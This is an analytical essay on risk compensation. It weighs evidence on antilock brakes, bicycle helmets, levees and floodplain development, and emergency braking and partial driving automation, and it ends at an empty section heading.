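Taxi drivers drive all day, so they have many chances to learn what their brakes can do. NHTSA wanted to know whether ordinary drivers also compensate. In an earlier experiment by Smiley and Rochford, 80 people drove on a closed course. Those who had heard about the benefits of antilock brakes and practised emergency stops with them for half an hour drove faster than people with ordinary brakes. Those who had only heard about the benefits did not drive significantly faster.

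In *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001) looked for the same effect on public roads. They pointed laser speed guns and video cameras from bridges over four Ohio highways, then used the number plates to check which of 7,464 vehicles had antilock brakes. Vehicles with the brakes averaged 69.9 mph, compared with 69.5 mph for those without.

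With this many vehicles, a simple comparison has about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.33 mph, so the observed difference of 0.4 mph would be statistically significant before any adjustment. The difference disappeared when Mazzae and colleagues adjusted for site, weather and vehicle age. The newest vehicles went about 1 mph faster than older ones and were presumably more likely to have antilock brakes. If three quarters of the newest vehicles had them and a little over a third of the others did, age alone would produce nearly all of the 0.4 mph difference.

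Mazzae and colleagues write in their report that brake type made no significant difference among drivers above any given speed. But their table gives p-values between 0.001 and 0.011 for vehicles doing at least 66, 67, 68 or 69 mph, which are significant by the standard they used. These comparisons don't appear to account for the vehicle's age, so the differences may only reflect that people in newer cars drive faster.

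A few drivers could also have responded more strongly than the average suggests. If one driver in twenty went 8 mph faster because of the brakes and nobody else changed, average speed would rise by only 0.4 mph. Mazzae and colleagues acknowledge that risk-takers or drunk drivers might behave differently from the average. Their measurements were taken in daylight and mostly on straight roads. They measured only speed, so they would have missed closer following, which Sagberg and colleagues saw in Oslo.

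The second NHTSA study recorded much more about far fewer people. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, lent instrumented cars to 12 commuters for two months. Each person drove one month with antilock brakes and one month without, and half had the antilock brakes first. The researchers disabled the system by removing a fuse. They gave the drivers a list of each car's features, including which brakes it had, but pretended that the study was about normal driving and that they were changing the cars because of a faulty sensor.

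The drivers' speed, acceleration, steering, lane changes and following distance did not differ significantly between the two months. Over their whole commutes, they averaged 65.1 mph with antilock brakes and 65.3 mph without. They left slightly longer gaps with antilock brakes, the opposite of the Oslo result, but the sensors that measured these gaps failed in half the cars.

With only 12 people, the study was likely to detect a change in behaviour only if it was large, at least about 0.9 standard deviations of the differences between each driver's two months. If those differences had a standard deviation of 2 mph, for example, the brakes would have had to change average speed by about 1.8 mph. Mazzae and colleagues treated the effect of age as a check that their method worked. Younger drivers were at least 5 mph over the limit for 60% of the distance, compared with 16% for older drivers.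 This confirms that the study could detect a very large difference, but the brakes may have had a much smaller effect.

The drivers also had little chance to learn how the brakes performed, because the system activated only 17 times in the whole study, often when someone braked over a bump. Only one of the 15 activations researchers could examine on video resembled an emergency. Someone who has owned a car with antilock brakes for years might drive differently.

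Many owners, however, may never learn enough about the brakes to change their driving. Mazzae and colleagues report that 18% of drivers in a telephone survey by NHTSA (2001) didn't know whether their car had antilock brakes. Most of those who did have them had received no instruction on their benefits. Some owners were overconfident and thought, for example, that the brakes let them follow other cars more closely. Probably only a minority of drivers compensate, which would fit both the Oslo result and NHTSA's failure to find a change in the average driver.

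### The crash records

NHTSA started this research because American crash records were puzzling. Kahane had compared cars from the first two model years in which antilock brakes were standard with the same models from the two years before. Kahane and Dang (2009), in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*, later made a similar comparison with data from 1995 to 2007. The table shows the estimated effect of the brakes on fatal crashes involving passenger cars.

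| Type of fatal crash | Kahane, 1989–93 | Kahane and Dang, 1995–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| With other vehicles on wet roads | −24% | −12% |
| With pedestrians or cyclists | −27% | −13% |
| Running off the road | +28% | +9% |
| All fatal crashes | About 0 | −1% |

The categories differ slightly. In the later study, for example, the first row includes snowy and icy roads but only crashes that were the driver's fault, and the second row includes collisions with animals.

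In both periods, the brakes prevented the crashes engineers expected them to prevent, but more cars ran off the road and rolled over or hit objects such as trees. These extra crashes offset nearly all of the lives saved. Kahane and Dang estimate that the brakes still reduced crashes of all severities combined by 6%.

Antilock brakes reduced deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, while the people most likely to die in the extra crashes were inside the car. Peltzman described a different pattern, in which safer cars protect their occupants and endanger everyone else. With antilock brakes, drivers bore much of the harm themselves, which should have discouraged them from taking more risk if they understood what was happening.

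An offset fraction calculated from these figures measures risk compensation only if crashes fell by less than forecast because drivers took more risk. If the German forecast of 10% to 15% fewer severe crashes also applied to American crashes in general, the 6% reduction would imply an offset of 0.4 to 0.6. The 1% reduction in fatal crashes would imply an offset of at least 0.9.

### Why did more cars run off the road?

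Risk compensation could cause this kind of crash. A driver who trusts the brakes might take a wet bend too fast, and antilock brakes can't stop the resulting skid. Kahane listed more aggressive driving on bends as one possible explanation, but stressed that neither crash nor test data had confirmed it.

Ordinary speeding is unlikely to account for an increase of 28%. A common rule of thumb is that fatal crashes rise with roughly the fourth power of average speed, so drivers would have had to go about 4 mph faster to produce that increase. The NHTSA speed checks found a rise one-tenth that size before any adjustment. Risk compensation could still explain the increase if drivers took more risk mainly on bends, or if a small group became much more reckless.

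Another possibility is that drivers used the brakes wrongly. People had learned to pump the pedal on slippery roads, which makes antilock brakes less effective, and some may have released the pedal when it vibrated. Others may have braked and swerved in a panic. With locked wheels the car would have skidded straight ahead, but with antilock brakes it still responded to steering, so a swerve could take it off the road.

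A British survey offers some support for this. *A survey of the effectiveness of ABS in reducing accidents* (Broughton and Baughan, 2000) received about 21,000 usable replies from car owners, who reported 1,684 accidents. Among drivers with antilock brakes, those who knew more about them had fewer accidents. Compensation might have produced the opposite result, since people need to know about the brakes to rely on them. But people who learn how their brakes work may also be more careful in other ways. Men over 55 reported more accidents with antilock brakes even if they understood them well.

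The change over time also fits the explanation that drivers were misusing the brakes. From 1995, safety organizations ran campaigns telling drivers to keep their foot on the pedal and steer, and the increase in fatal run-off-road crashes was much smaller from then on. If drivers had gradually learned to trust the brakes and take more risk, the increase would probably have grown.

Yet misuse doesn't explain everything. In NHTSA's test-track experiments, drivers sometimes steered too much in an emergency, but this rarely took them off the road. Even after the campaigns, antilock brakes were associated with 34% more fatal run-off-road crashes on wet, snowy or icy roads, where they activate most often. On dry roads the increase was only 4% and not statistically significant. Drivers might have been misusing the brakes on slippery roads or trusting them too much there, but the crash records don't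 show which. Neither explanation easily accounts for the earlier data, in which the increase was about the same on wet and dry roads. Kahane and Dang wrote that they still had no convincing explanation.

Differences between drivers can also distort the crash figures. In the British survey, drivers with antilock brakes initially appeared to have 10% fewer accidents, but they were also more likely to be middle-aged men and drove more miles. After Broughton and Baughan adjusted for differences like these, the reduction was 3%, and the true effect could plausibly have been between a 12% reduction and a 7% increase.

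This explanation works less well for the American puzzle. Kahane compared cars of the same model just before and after antilock brakes became standard, so most buyers had not specifically chosen them. Worse drivers would probably also have more crashes of most kinds, but these drivers hit fewer pedestrians and ran off the road more often. In Munich, assignment was random, so differences between drivers are unlikely to explain the different mix of crashes.

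Misuse probably accounts for part of the early increase, but there is no good estimate of how much was due to misuse rather than riskier driving. The question later became less important in practice because manufacturers added electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a car from skidding sideways. Kahane and Dang cite an estimate that it reduces fatal run-off-road crashes in cars by 36%. Combined with the 9% increase from antilock brakes, that gives a net reduction of about 30%. If drivers compensate for stability control, most of its large benefit evidently remains.

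### When a device appears to have no effect

Some researchers have treated the lack of a safety benefit as evidence of risk compensation. Mannering, Maheshri and Winston (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, followed individual drivers in Washington State, which let them account for safety-conscious people being more likely to get airbags and antilock brakes. They found that neither device had a significant effect on collisions or injuries, and suggested that drivers had given up the extra safety to make faster trips.

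The sample was too small to support this conclusion about antilock brakes. Purdue News reports that the 1,307 drivers had 614 accidents over five years and that 270 of them switched to antilock brakes. If they switched halfway through on average and crashed as often as everyone else, they would have had about 63 accidents after the switch. Even if they kept the full benefit of the brakes, a 6% reduction like the one Kahane and Dang found would mean about four fewer accidents, which is too few to detect because chance alone would typically change the total by about eight.

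## Bicycle helmets

Cyclists can feel a helmet for the whole ride, but like a seat belt, it protects them only in a crash. Opponents of helmet laws often argue that wearers ride more dangerously and so lose the protection. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the research on this claim and found little or no support for it.

### Counting 23 studies

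Esmaeilikia and colleagues searched five research databases in May 2017 for peer-reviewed papers on cycling, helmets and risk. They screened 145 papers, including four from other sources. Of the 23 they kept, eight were surveys, eight used crash records and seven were experiments. By their count, 18 did not support risk compensation, three were mixed and two supported it. In ten of the studies, helmet wearers behaved more safely than other cyclists.

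The count of 18 to 2 is less decisive than it looks because many of the 18 studies hardly bear on the question. One was a survey of schoolchildren in which those who didn't wear helmets scored higher on a scale of drinking, smoking, skipping school and bullying. That shows something about which children wear helmets, but not whether a helmet changes how a child rides. The reviewers themselves judged that only three of the 23 studies measured a change in how people cycled when they put a helmet on.

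The two supportive studies are also indirect, because neither measured risk-taking by cyclists. One measured how much room drivers leave when they overtake a cyclist, and the other measured how people play a computer game with a helmet on.

The score also depends on how the reviewers classified the studies. Two Norwegian experiments count among the 18, although the experimenters thought they had found risk compensation. Counting them as supportive would make the score 16 to 4. Two of the reviewers, Jake Olivier and Igor Radun, were also already involved in the dispute, having published critiques of the supportive studies, though their arguments may still be right.

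### Who chooses to wear a helmet

The main problem with the surveys and crash records is that cautious people may be more likely to wear helmets. Esmaeilikia and colleagues describe data from San Francisco on collisions between cyclists and motor vehicles, in which the cyclist was at fault in 37% of cases when wearing a helmet and 55% when not. A helmet is unlikely to have made anyone that much more careful, so the difference probably reflects the kind of person who wears one.

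If cautious cyclists are more likely to wear helmets, a survey can miss a good deal of risk compensation. Suppose, with invented figures, that without helmets cautious cyclists run 5% of red lights and bold ones run 15%. Wearing a helmet makes both groups run a fifth more, so the rates rise to 6% and 18%. If 80% of helmet wearers are cautious but only 30% of other cyclists are, helmet wearers run 8.4% of red lights and the others run 12%. A survey would find that helmet wearers run fewer red lights, even though they run more than they would without helmets.

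People's choices about when to wear a helmet can also be mistaken for risk compensation. Schleinitz, Petzoldt and Gehlert (2018), in *Risk compensation?*, fitted cameras and speed sensors to the bicycles of 76 people in Germany, who wore helmets on 56% of their trips. They rode faster on trips with helmets, but these trips were also longer, and the difference in speed disappeared after the researchers adjusted for trip length and other factors. The researchers concluded that people who expect to ride fast put on a helmet because they know that riding fast is riskier. However, adjusting for trip length would hide any compensation that took the form of longer rides.

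Seat-belt researchers dealt with the problem that people choose whether to wear a belt by studying laws that required it. A helmet law in New South Wales allows a similar test. It raised helmet use among cyclists aged 16 and over from 25% in 1990 to 77% in 1991, and observers found that cyclists obeyed traffic rules slightly more often after the law than before. Esmaeilikia and colleagues excluded this survey from their count because it was not peer-reviewed, but it is more informative than most of the studies they included. However, the law may have put some people off cycling. If the least law-abiding cyclists gave up, average behaviour would have improved even if no individual cyclist had changed.

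### Free helmets in Bordeaux

In 2009 and 2010, researchers in Bordeaux lent bicycles to 1,798 people and randomly gave them a free helmet, a brochure promoting helmets, both or neither. Cameras at five places in the city centre recorded how fast they rode. Messiah and colleagues reported in 2012 that men averaged 19.2 km/h with a helmet and 16.8 km/h without one, while women rode at the same speed either way. They attributed the men's extra speed to risk compensation, but thought the effect too small to cancel the benefit of the helmet. However, participants chose for themselves whether to wear a helmet, so the men who wore one may have ridden faster for other reasons.

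Radun, Radun and colleagues (2018) argue in *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets* that this conclusion is false. Messiah and colleagues had not measured anyone's speed before handing out the helmets, and men wore them in only 5.1% of the observations. The few men who wore them may have always ridden fast, or the same man may have worn his helmet for a long weekend ride and left it at home when he rode slowly to work. Messiah and colleagues had written that reverse causality was unlikely because the participants were new to helmets, but a man new to helmets can still choose to wear one because he rides fast.

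Comparing everyone who received a helmet with everyone who didn't would have removed this bias, but it would have revealed almost nothing because so few people wore the helmets. Cyclists wore one in only 99 of the 2,621 observations, and 84 of those 99 came from the groups that had received one. If the cameras recorded people who received helmets about as often as people who didn't, helmet use differed between them by about 5 percentage points. Even if a helmet made every wearer 2.4 km/h faster, their average speeds would differ by only about 0.13 km/h.

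Radun and colleagues found that 15 of 20 publications that had cited the Bordeaux study by April 2017 treated it as evidence of risk compensation, and only two questioned it. Two members of the team admit that they had made the same mistake in their own Finnish report.

### The balloon game

In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) decided at random who would wear a helmet, which avoided the problem of people choosing for themselves. They told the 80 participants that the study was a test of an eye tracker, which was in fact a sham. It was mounted on a bicycle helmet for 39 of them and on a baseball cap for the other 41. The participants then played a game in which each button press inflated a balloon on a screen and earned them pretend money. They could bank the money at any time, but lost it if the balloon burst.

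On balloons that didn't burst, people in helmets pressed the button 40 times on average and people in caps 31 times. The difference was 0.59 standard deviations, which is fairly large for a psychology experiment. People in helmets also scored 0.73 standard deviations higher on a questionnaire about their desire for thrills and new experiences.

Taking more risk, up to a point, raised average earnings in this game. Each balloon burst at a random point between 1 and 128 presses, so the best strategy was to stop at 64. Someone who always stopped at 40 would earn about 17% more on average than someone who always stopped at 31. The people in caps were too cautious, and the helmets, if they had any effect, improved the play of the people wearing them.

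It is also doubtful that the helmets caused the difference. Radun and Lajunen point out in *Bicycle helmets and the experimenter effect* that the experimenters knew the purpose of the study and spent time adjusting each person's headgear, so they may have conveyed their expectations. The participants may also have been students who knew about the laboratory's well-publicized helmet research. The questionnaire result is suspect too, because the questionnaire measures a personality trait that should not change when someone puts on a helmet. Gamble and Walker gave it only after people had put on their headgear, so they couldn't check whether the two groups had differed from the start.

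Gamble and Walker suggest that wearing the helmet unconsciously made people think of safety, which made them bolder. Psychologists call this priming, and several well-known priming results have failed to replicate. The effect would also be an odd kind of risk compensation, since the helmet didn't make the game safer and the players had no reason to think of it as safety equipment. The experiment needs repeating with experimenters who don't know what it is meant to show, and preferably with participants who are riding bicycles.

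### Downhill in Oslo

The Norwegian experiments did put people on bicycles. Phillips, Fyhri and Sagberg (2011), in a paper also called *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets*, had 35 volunteers ride 0.4 km downhill, once with a helmet and once without. People who usually wore a helmet rode more slowly and said they felt at more risk without one. People who didn't usually wear one rode at the same speed either way. A second experiment in 2013, in which 27 people rode with one hand on the handlebars, had the same result.

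The researchers took this as evidence that habitual wearers ride faster because a helmet makes them feel safer. Esmaeilikia and colleagues object that the effect is in the wrong direction, because slowing down without a helmet doesn't prove that anyone sped up when they first started wearing one. This is a fair point, since someone who has worn a helmet for years may feel exposed without it, just as many drivers feel uneasy without a seat belt, and may ride more carefully until the feeling wears off. But the result is also consistent with compensation. If people speed up gradually over their first months with a helmet, habitual wearers would ride faster with it than without it, and newcomers would show no change on their first ride.

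To find out whether people take more risks as they get used to a helmet, researchers need to follow them over that period. Fyhri, Sundfør and colleagues (2018) began to do this with 31 people who didn't usually wear one. Each rode 2.4 km downhill with and without a helmet, cycled in the helmet for one and a half to two hours, and then repeated both descents. The helmet had no statistically significant effect on their speed before or after the practice. Fyhri and colleagues concluded that helmets are unlikely to cause risk compensation.

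Two hours is a short time to form a habit, though. Weber, Sundfør and Fyhri (2017) describe a trial designed to last three weeks, in which a phone app records the speed of 40 cyclists and a randomly chosen half wear a helmet on every trip. This is a much better length, but with 20 people in each group the trial would probably detect only a large effect, of around 0.9 standard deviations.

The best evidence on how cyclists respond to their own helmets comes from fewer than a hundred Norwegians and one Australian survey. It shows no sign that people ride more dangerously soon after they start wearing a helmet, which fits Evans's observation that drivers respond little to devices that only make crashes more survivable. Their riding could still change slowly over months or years. These studies measured speed or obedience to traffic rules, not injuries, so we can't calculate an offset fraction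 from them.

### Drivers who overtake

Drivers may also respond to a cyclist's helmet. Walker (2007), in *Drivers overtaking bicyclists*, fitted a distance sensor to his bicycle and rode 320 km around Salisbury and Bristol, sometimes with a helmet and sometimes without. He recorded 2,355 vehicles overtaking him. On average, they left about 1.6 m when he rode without a helmet and 8.5 cm less when he wore one.

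Olivier and Walter (2013) reanalysed Walker's data in *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing*. Adjusting for vehicle size, city and Walker's distance from the kerb reduced the difference to 5.8 cm. His distance from the kerb mattered because drivers left more room when he rode near it, which he did more often without a helmet. The remaining difference was statistically significant, but Olivier and Walter argued that it was unimportant because only passes within a metre are dangerous. Such passes were not significantly more common when he wore a helmet.

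The counts they published show where the difference lies.

| Room left by the driver | With helmet | Without helmet |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 m | 5.2% | 4.1% |
| 1 to 1.5 m | 45.6% | 38.9% |
| 1.5 to 2 m | 39.6% | 42.1% |
| More than 2 m | 9.6% | 14.9% |

When the rider wore a helmet, the main change was that drivers made fewer very wide passes and more moderately wide ones. It is unclear whether they also passed dangerously close more often, because only 109 vehicles came within a metre. After adjustment, the odds of a pass that close might have been anywhere from 24% lower to 68% higher with a helmet. Olivier and Walter calculated that a study would need about 14,000 passes to have a good chance of detecting a 22% increase in the odds.

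They also argued that the average difference was statistically significant because Walker's sample was large. A large sample can reveal differences too small to matter, but it doesn't make false positives more likely.

Walker and Robinson (2019), in *Bicycle helmet wearing is associated with closer overtaking by drivers*, replied that sorting passes into "close" and "not close" discards most of the information, and that a slightly different definition of "close" would reverse the conclusion. Olivier and Walter had found a significant effect when they set the limit at 1.5 m. Walker and Robinson's new analysis found that drivers left helmeted riders an average of 0.23 standard deviations less room. The two sides therefore agree that drivers came somewhat closer on average, but disagree about whether this endangers anyone.

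The study's design raises a more basic doubt because Walker was the only rider, and he knew when he was wearing a helmet and what he expected to happen. Radun and Lajunen suggest, as pure speculation, that he might have turned his head more often without a helmet, which drivers could have taken as a sign that he was about to turn. Testing this would require several riders who don't know the hypothesis.

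Walker suggests two reasons why drivers might have responded to the helmet. They may have thought a collision would do less harm, which would be risk compensation, although he doubts that many drivers would consider any collision acceptable. Or they may have thought a collision was less likely, since earlier research had found that drivers consider helmeted cyclists more sensible and predictable. He also recorded 281 passes on one stretch of road, sometimes wearing a long wig to look like a woman from behind. Drivers left him 14 cm more room when he wore the wig, perhaps because they expected a woman to ride less predictably or thought her more vulnerable.

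Under either explanation, the driver makes the cyclist less safe, and the cyclist bears most of the harm if the driver has misjudged. Cyclists could lose protection this way without changing how they ride, so an experiment that measures only their speed would miss the loss. The driver also meets Hedlund's conditions better than the cyclist does, because the driver can see the helmet, wants to get past and decides how much room to leave.

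## Levees and building on floodplains

People respond to a levee, an embankment that keeps a river off the low land beside it, over decades and mostly through organizations, whereas a driver can respond to better brakes within seconds. A council zones the land for housing, a developer builds, banks lend to the buyers and a firm moves its warehouse in. Because the town floods less often, more property ends up where the water would go if the levee failed, even if nobody involved is careless.

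Levees therefore resemble AI delegation more closely than seat belts or brakes do. A town that builds behind its levee and a company that gives a more reliable AI system higher-stakes work have both made a planned decision that increases the harm a failure would do. Both may then go years without seeing such a failure.

### Gilbert White and the levee effect

In *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945), the geographer Gilbert White wrote that "flood losses are largely acts of man." In most American river basins, floods had changed little, but people had moved into their path. He thought federal policy encouraged this. The government paid for much of the protection, which made life safer for people already on the floodplain and drew in others who might have stayed away.

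Researchers now call this the levee effect. The levee stops the small, frequent floods, so residents gradually forget that the land is dangerous. The land is flat, close to the river and now usually dry, so its price rises and developers build on it. When a flood eventually overtops or breaches the levee, the water reaches far more property than it would have before. White pointed out that levees are worse than other flood works when this happens. A reservoir still prevents part of the loss in a flood that exceeds its design, but an overtopped levee allows the maximum loss.

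A U.S. Army Corps of Engineers history credits White with demonstrating that flood works can increase damage. White himself thought that reservoirs and channel works might raise average yearly losses by attracting new building, but he called the evidence "meager." He also wrote that levees apparently didn't cause major changes in how cities used their land.

He and five colleagues returned to the subject in a 1958 book. They found that average yearly flood losses had kept rising although the country had spent $4 billion on reducing the danger since 1936, according to Resources for the Future's *The Rush to Build Below the Flood Marks*. Some developers started building before construction of the flood defences had begun. As with the long rise in American driving, though, the national trend can't show how much of the increase the protection caused.

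### A smaller average loss and a larger worst loss

As an invented example, suppose a town has $100 million of property on a floodplain and any flood would destroy all of it. A levee cuts the yearly chance of a flood from 1 in 20 to 1 in 200, which is the standard California now requires of urban levees, according to PreventionWeb. The value of the property behind the levee then grows fivefold.

| | Yearly chance of flooding | Average yearly loss | Loss in one flood |
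|---|---|---|---|
| No levee | 1 in 20 | $5 million | $100 million |
| Levee, no new building | 1 in 200 | $0.5 million | $100 million |
| Levee, five times the property | 1 in 200 | $2.5 million | $500 million |

The average loss still falls by half, but it would have fallen by 90% without the new building, so the offset fraction is about 0.44. Property would have to grow tenfold to cancel the whole reduction in average loss, although the worst single loss is already five times as large.

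The town is unlikely to learn this from experience. Over 30 years, it has a 14% chance of at least one flood with the levee, compared with 79% without it. Most towns with such a levee would have no flood losses in that time, so their loss records would be the same whether the property behind the levee had grown fivefold or not at all.

The example also overstates the levee's benefit, because real floods vary in depth and a levee stops the shallow ones. If the floods it stops would have destroyed only a fifth of the property, while the rarer ones that overtop it destroy everything, the average loss without the levee is $1.4 million a year, not $5 million. With the levee and five times the property, the average loss is still $2.5 million, which is now nearly 80% higher than without the levee. The extra building therefore causes backfire, whereas the same amount left half the benefit in the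 first version.

Whether the average or the worst loss matters more depends on who pays. A national government that pays for damage in hundreds of towns can treat each flood as part of a fairly steady bill. A single town can't, because it loses its homes, employers and tax revenue on the same day. It might recover from a $100 million flood about every twenty years, but not from a single $500 million flood.

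Levees can also reduce average flood damage while leaving some people worse off. UC Davis' *Behind the Levee* reports that levees in one Mississippi levee district prevented $51 million of flood damage a year but increased the risk of damage for a third of the homes behind them.

People behind a levee may also take less care to prepare for floods. *The interplay between structural flood protection, population density, and flood mortality* compares two urban and two rural areas along the Jamuna River in Bangladesh, where only one bank has a levee and the authorities have reliably maintained only parts of it. Population density rose more in the better-protected areas, which also had higher death rates in the 2017 floods. Complacency is a plausible reason, but with only four areas, differences in how deep the water was or how quickly it arrived could also explain the result.

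### How much more people build

The broadest American study is Ding, Lin and colleagues' *Reversal of the levee effect towards sustainable floodplain management* (2023). They combined a national database of levees with about 70 years of yearly land-use maps. They aligned the levees by year of completion, totalled the urban area behind them, and compared its growth rate before and after completion. They did the same for the surrounding counties, to account for places that were growing anyway.

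Urban growth sped up by 62% on the protected floodplains and by 29% in the counties. Floodplain growth therefore increased by about a quarter relative to county growth, which is a better estimate of the levee effect than 62%. In its account of the work, *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains*, the team acknowledges that the study measures urban growth and not the risk that comes with it.

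Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, compared how the rate of housing construction changed in areas that got a new levee and in areas without one. They found that levees raised the rate by more than 50%. The effect lasted for decades but weakened over time.

These effects on the rate of building are large, but they offset only a small part of the safety gain. Suppose the number of homes on a floodplain would grow by 2% a year without a levee and by 3% with one. After 30 years there would be about a third more homes with the levee than without it. In the first version of the worked example, the extra homes would offset only about 4% of the reduction in average loss. In the version where the levee stops only the shallow floods, they would offset about 19%. Neither is close to backfire, though a flood that overtopped the levee would reach about a third more homes.

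The value of the homes behind levees can change as well as their number. Longenecker (2019), in *Evaluating the effects of induced development on flood hazards and losses*, used tax records from eight American cities to compare areas with and without levees, before and after construction. Levees were associated with an increase in the value of the housing at risk. Ouazad and Kahn (2025), in *Time Consistent Infrastructure Investments*, followed city neighbourhoods from 1940 to 2010, which includes the wave of federal levee building after the Flood Control Act of 1936. By 1960, average house values behind levees had risen by nearly 15% relative to unprotected neighbourhoods in the same county. However, part of a house's price is the price of its land, which a flood doesn't destroy.

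Ouazad and Kahn's results on population are less clear. In their simplest comparison, protected neighbourhoods had more people and housing for about four decades but less of both by 2000. When they compared neighbourhoods close to the boundary of a protected area, those inside it generally became denser.

### Whether growth came first

Levees are often built in places that are already developed. Kansas City already had industry on its floodplain when its business leaders began lobbying for river works, and it flooded in 1903, 1908, 1943 and 1951, according to PreventionWeb. A simple comparison of places with and without levees would show more buildings behind the levees, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the levees had attracted them.

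The way officials choose levee sites makes this problem worse. The Army Corps of Engineers, which builds most federal levees, compares the cost of a levee with the damage it would prevent. Planetizen (2018), summarizing a ProPublica investigation, reports that these calculations favour expensive property. White wrote that some investigators in his day raised their estimates of future flood damage by a percentage to allow for expected development, so a levee was easier to justify in a growing town than in a stagnant one.

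Comparing growth before and after construction removes part of this bias, and comparing it with growth in the county removes more. But a council that plans to expand along the river may get a levee for that purpose. Floodplain growth will then speed up relative to the county, even if the council would have expanded there without the levee. Ouazad and Kahn's comparison of neighbourhoods on either side of a boundary is less likely to have this problem, though a council's plan could follow the same boundary.

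The bias can also make a levee's effect on development look too small. The neighbourhoods in Ouazad and Kahn's study that later got levees started with cheaper houses and fewer people than others, so they were not obviously about to grow quickly. If developers build because they expect a levee, a before-and-after comparison will count those buildings as growth that happened without it.

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott used this situation as an example in 1977. Suppose it would be best if nobody built on a floodplain, but once houses are there, protecting them is worth the cost. People who understand this will build, because they know the government will then protect them. If the government could commit to never building a levee, they would not build there, and no levee would be needed. In Ouazad and Kahn's simulations, a government that couldn't commit to a long-term plan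 built a much larger levee system than one that could, and three to four times as many people moved onto the floodplain.

### Insurance and building rules

White suggested national flood insurance in 1945, partly because premiums that matched the hazard would make property owners more aware of it. Congress created a National Flood Insurance Program in 1968, and from 1973 it required insurance for homes with federally backed mortgages in mapped flood zones. Ding and colleagues found that the levee effect weakened and then reversed from the late 1970s, and they attribute much of this change to such laws.

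This explanation has a problem, because the rules mostly stop applying behind a levee that meets the insurance program's requirements. Larry Buss, an Army Corps official quoted in *Unnatural Disaster*, an article on flooding along the Mississippi, says there is no longer any floodplain management behind such a levee. Longenecker likewise found that homeowners became more vulnerable to losses because accrediting a levee cancels the requirement to buy insurance. If the rules don't apply there, they can't have slowed building directly, though they may have made people more aware of floods in general. Later levees may also have protected different kinds of places. Ding and colleagues show that some floodplains were already completely built up before they got levees, so growth there could hardly have sped up.

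Local restrictions do seem to limit building on floodplains as a whole. Diana Udel of University of Miami News reports on a national study that found 87% of communities had limited new housing there. In Florida, 21% of new homes were on floodplains, compared with the 40% researchers would expect if builders had ignored flood risk.

The official boundary of a flood zone may make people feel safe. Sanchez, Lawrimore and colleagues (2024) found in *The safe development paradox of the United States regulatory floodplain* that 24% of developed land in the country lies immediately outside the mapped 100-year floodplain, the area with at least a 1% chance of flooding each year. They consider this disproportionate and suggest that the rules encourage it. But people also like to live near water, and developers who build just outside the line at least avoid the most dangerous land.

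### When the extra building is worth it

As with faster driving, the extra building may be worth the added risk. White thought officials should count more productive use of the land as one reason to build a levee. In the first version of the worked example, the extra $400 million of property raises the average annual loss by $2 million. If using that land instead of higher ground is worth more than $2 million a year to the town, the town gains on average.

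Some towns have little higher ground to build on. Winona, Minnesota, has 25,000 people on a few square miles between the Mississippi and 500-foot bluffs. Scientific American's *Levees and the illusion of Flood Control* calculates that its levee prevented damage in 10 of its first 26 years.

But buyers may misjudge the risk. Legal Planet's *The Quest to Tame the River* (2014), a review of a history of Mississippi floods, describes buyers moving in behind levees built to hold a "hundred-year flood" without knowing what the phrase means. Over a 30-year mortgage, such a levee has a 26% chance of facing at least one bigger flood.

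Levees also create moral hazard. White objected that the national treasury bore much of the cost for people who chose to live on floodplains. Neighbours may lose too, because a levee can push water onto land outside it. Bradt and Aldy (2023), in *Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience*, used repeat home sales to study Army Corps levees built since 1990. Protected homes gained about 3% in value, while nearby unprotected homes lost about 1%. In total, owners behind the levees gained $862 million and their neighbours lost $631 million. The neighbours' loss is a direct effect of the levee, not risk compensation, because it would have happened even if nobody had built new houses.

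Bradt and Aldy compared costs with benefits for the projects whose construction costs they could find. Most of these projects cost more than their measured benefits, although the comparison left out effects on the wider regional economy. Three in ten projects increased flood risk in a county other than the one they protected. In those places, the officials who ask for a levee and later decide how much to build behind it don't answer to everyone it puts at risk.

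## Cars that steer and brake under a driver's supervision

Partial driving automation works safely only if the driver pays attention. The car stays in its lane and keeps a set distance from the car in front, while the driver watches the road and takes over when the system makes a mistake or can't handle a situation. By 2023, more than half of new car models in America offered such a system, as Cicchino (2024) notes in *Convenience or safety system?*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit research body.

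Automatic emergency braking relies on similar sensors but requires no change in driving. It brakes only when the car is about to hit something, so on most journeys it does nothing. By Hedlund's conditions, drivers should compensate much more for partial automation, because they notice it whenever it is on and it leaves them free to do something else.

### What emergency braking achieves

The largest American study, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), comes from PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and NHTSA share data. It found that cars with emergency braking ran into the vehicle in front 49% less often than cars without it. The reduction was 55% for crashes that caused moderate or worse injuries and 42% for those that caused serious or fatal ones. The overall reduction was 46% for cars from 2015 to 2017 and 52% for those from 2021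 to 2023, so if drivers of newer cars rely more on emergency braking, better technology has outweighed the effect of that reliance.

This method could miss some compensation. PARTS used crashes that emergency braking should not affect as a measure of how much people drove. If emergency braking made drivers careless in general, those crashes would increase too, and the comparison would hide part of the harm. Cicchino avoided this problem by counting crashes per mile. On freeways, Nissan Rogues with emergency braking had about half as many of these rear-end crashes as Rogues without it, which agrees closely with PARTS. Even if emergency braking could prevent every such crash, a reduction of half would imply an offset fraction of at most about 0.5.

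Emergency braking has limits that drivers who rely on it might not know about. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) reports that equipped cars appeared more often than expected in rear-end crashes on curves and wintry roads. Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (2026) reports that four 2026 models all avoided collisions in standard intersection tests, but three of them failed when another vehicle turned into their path.

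### Four weeks with a car that steers

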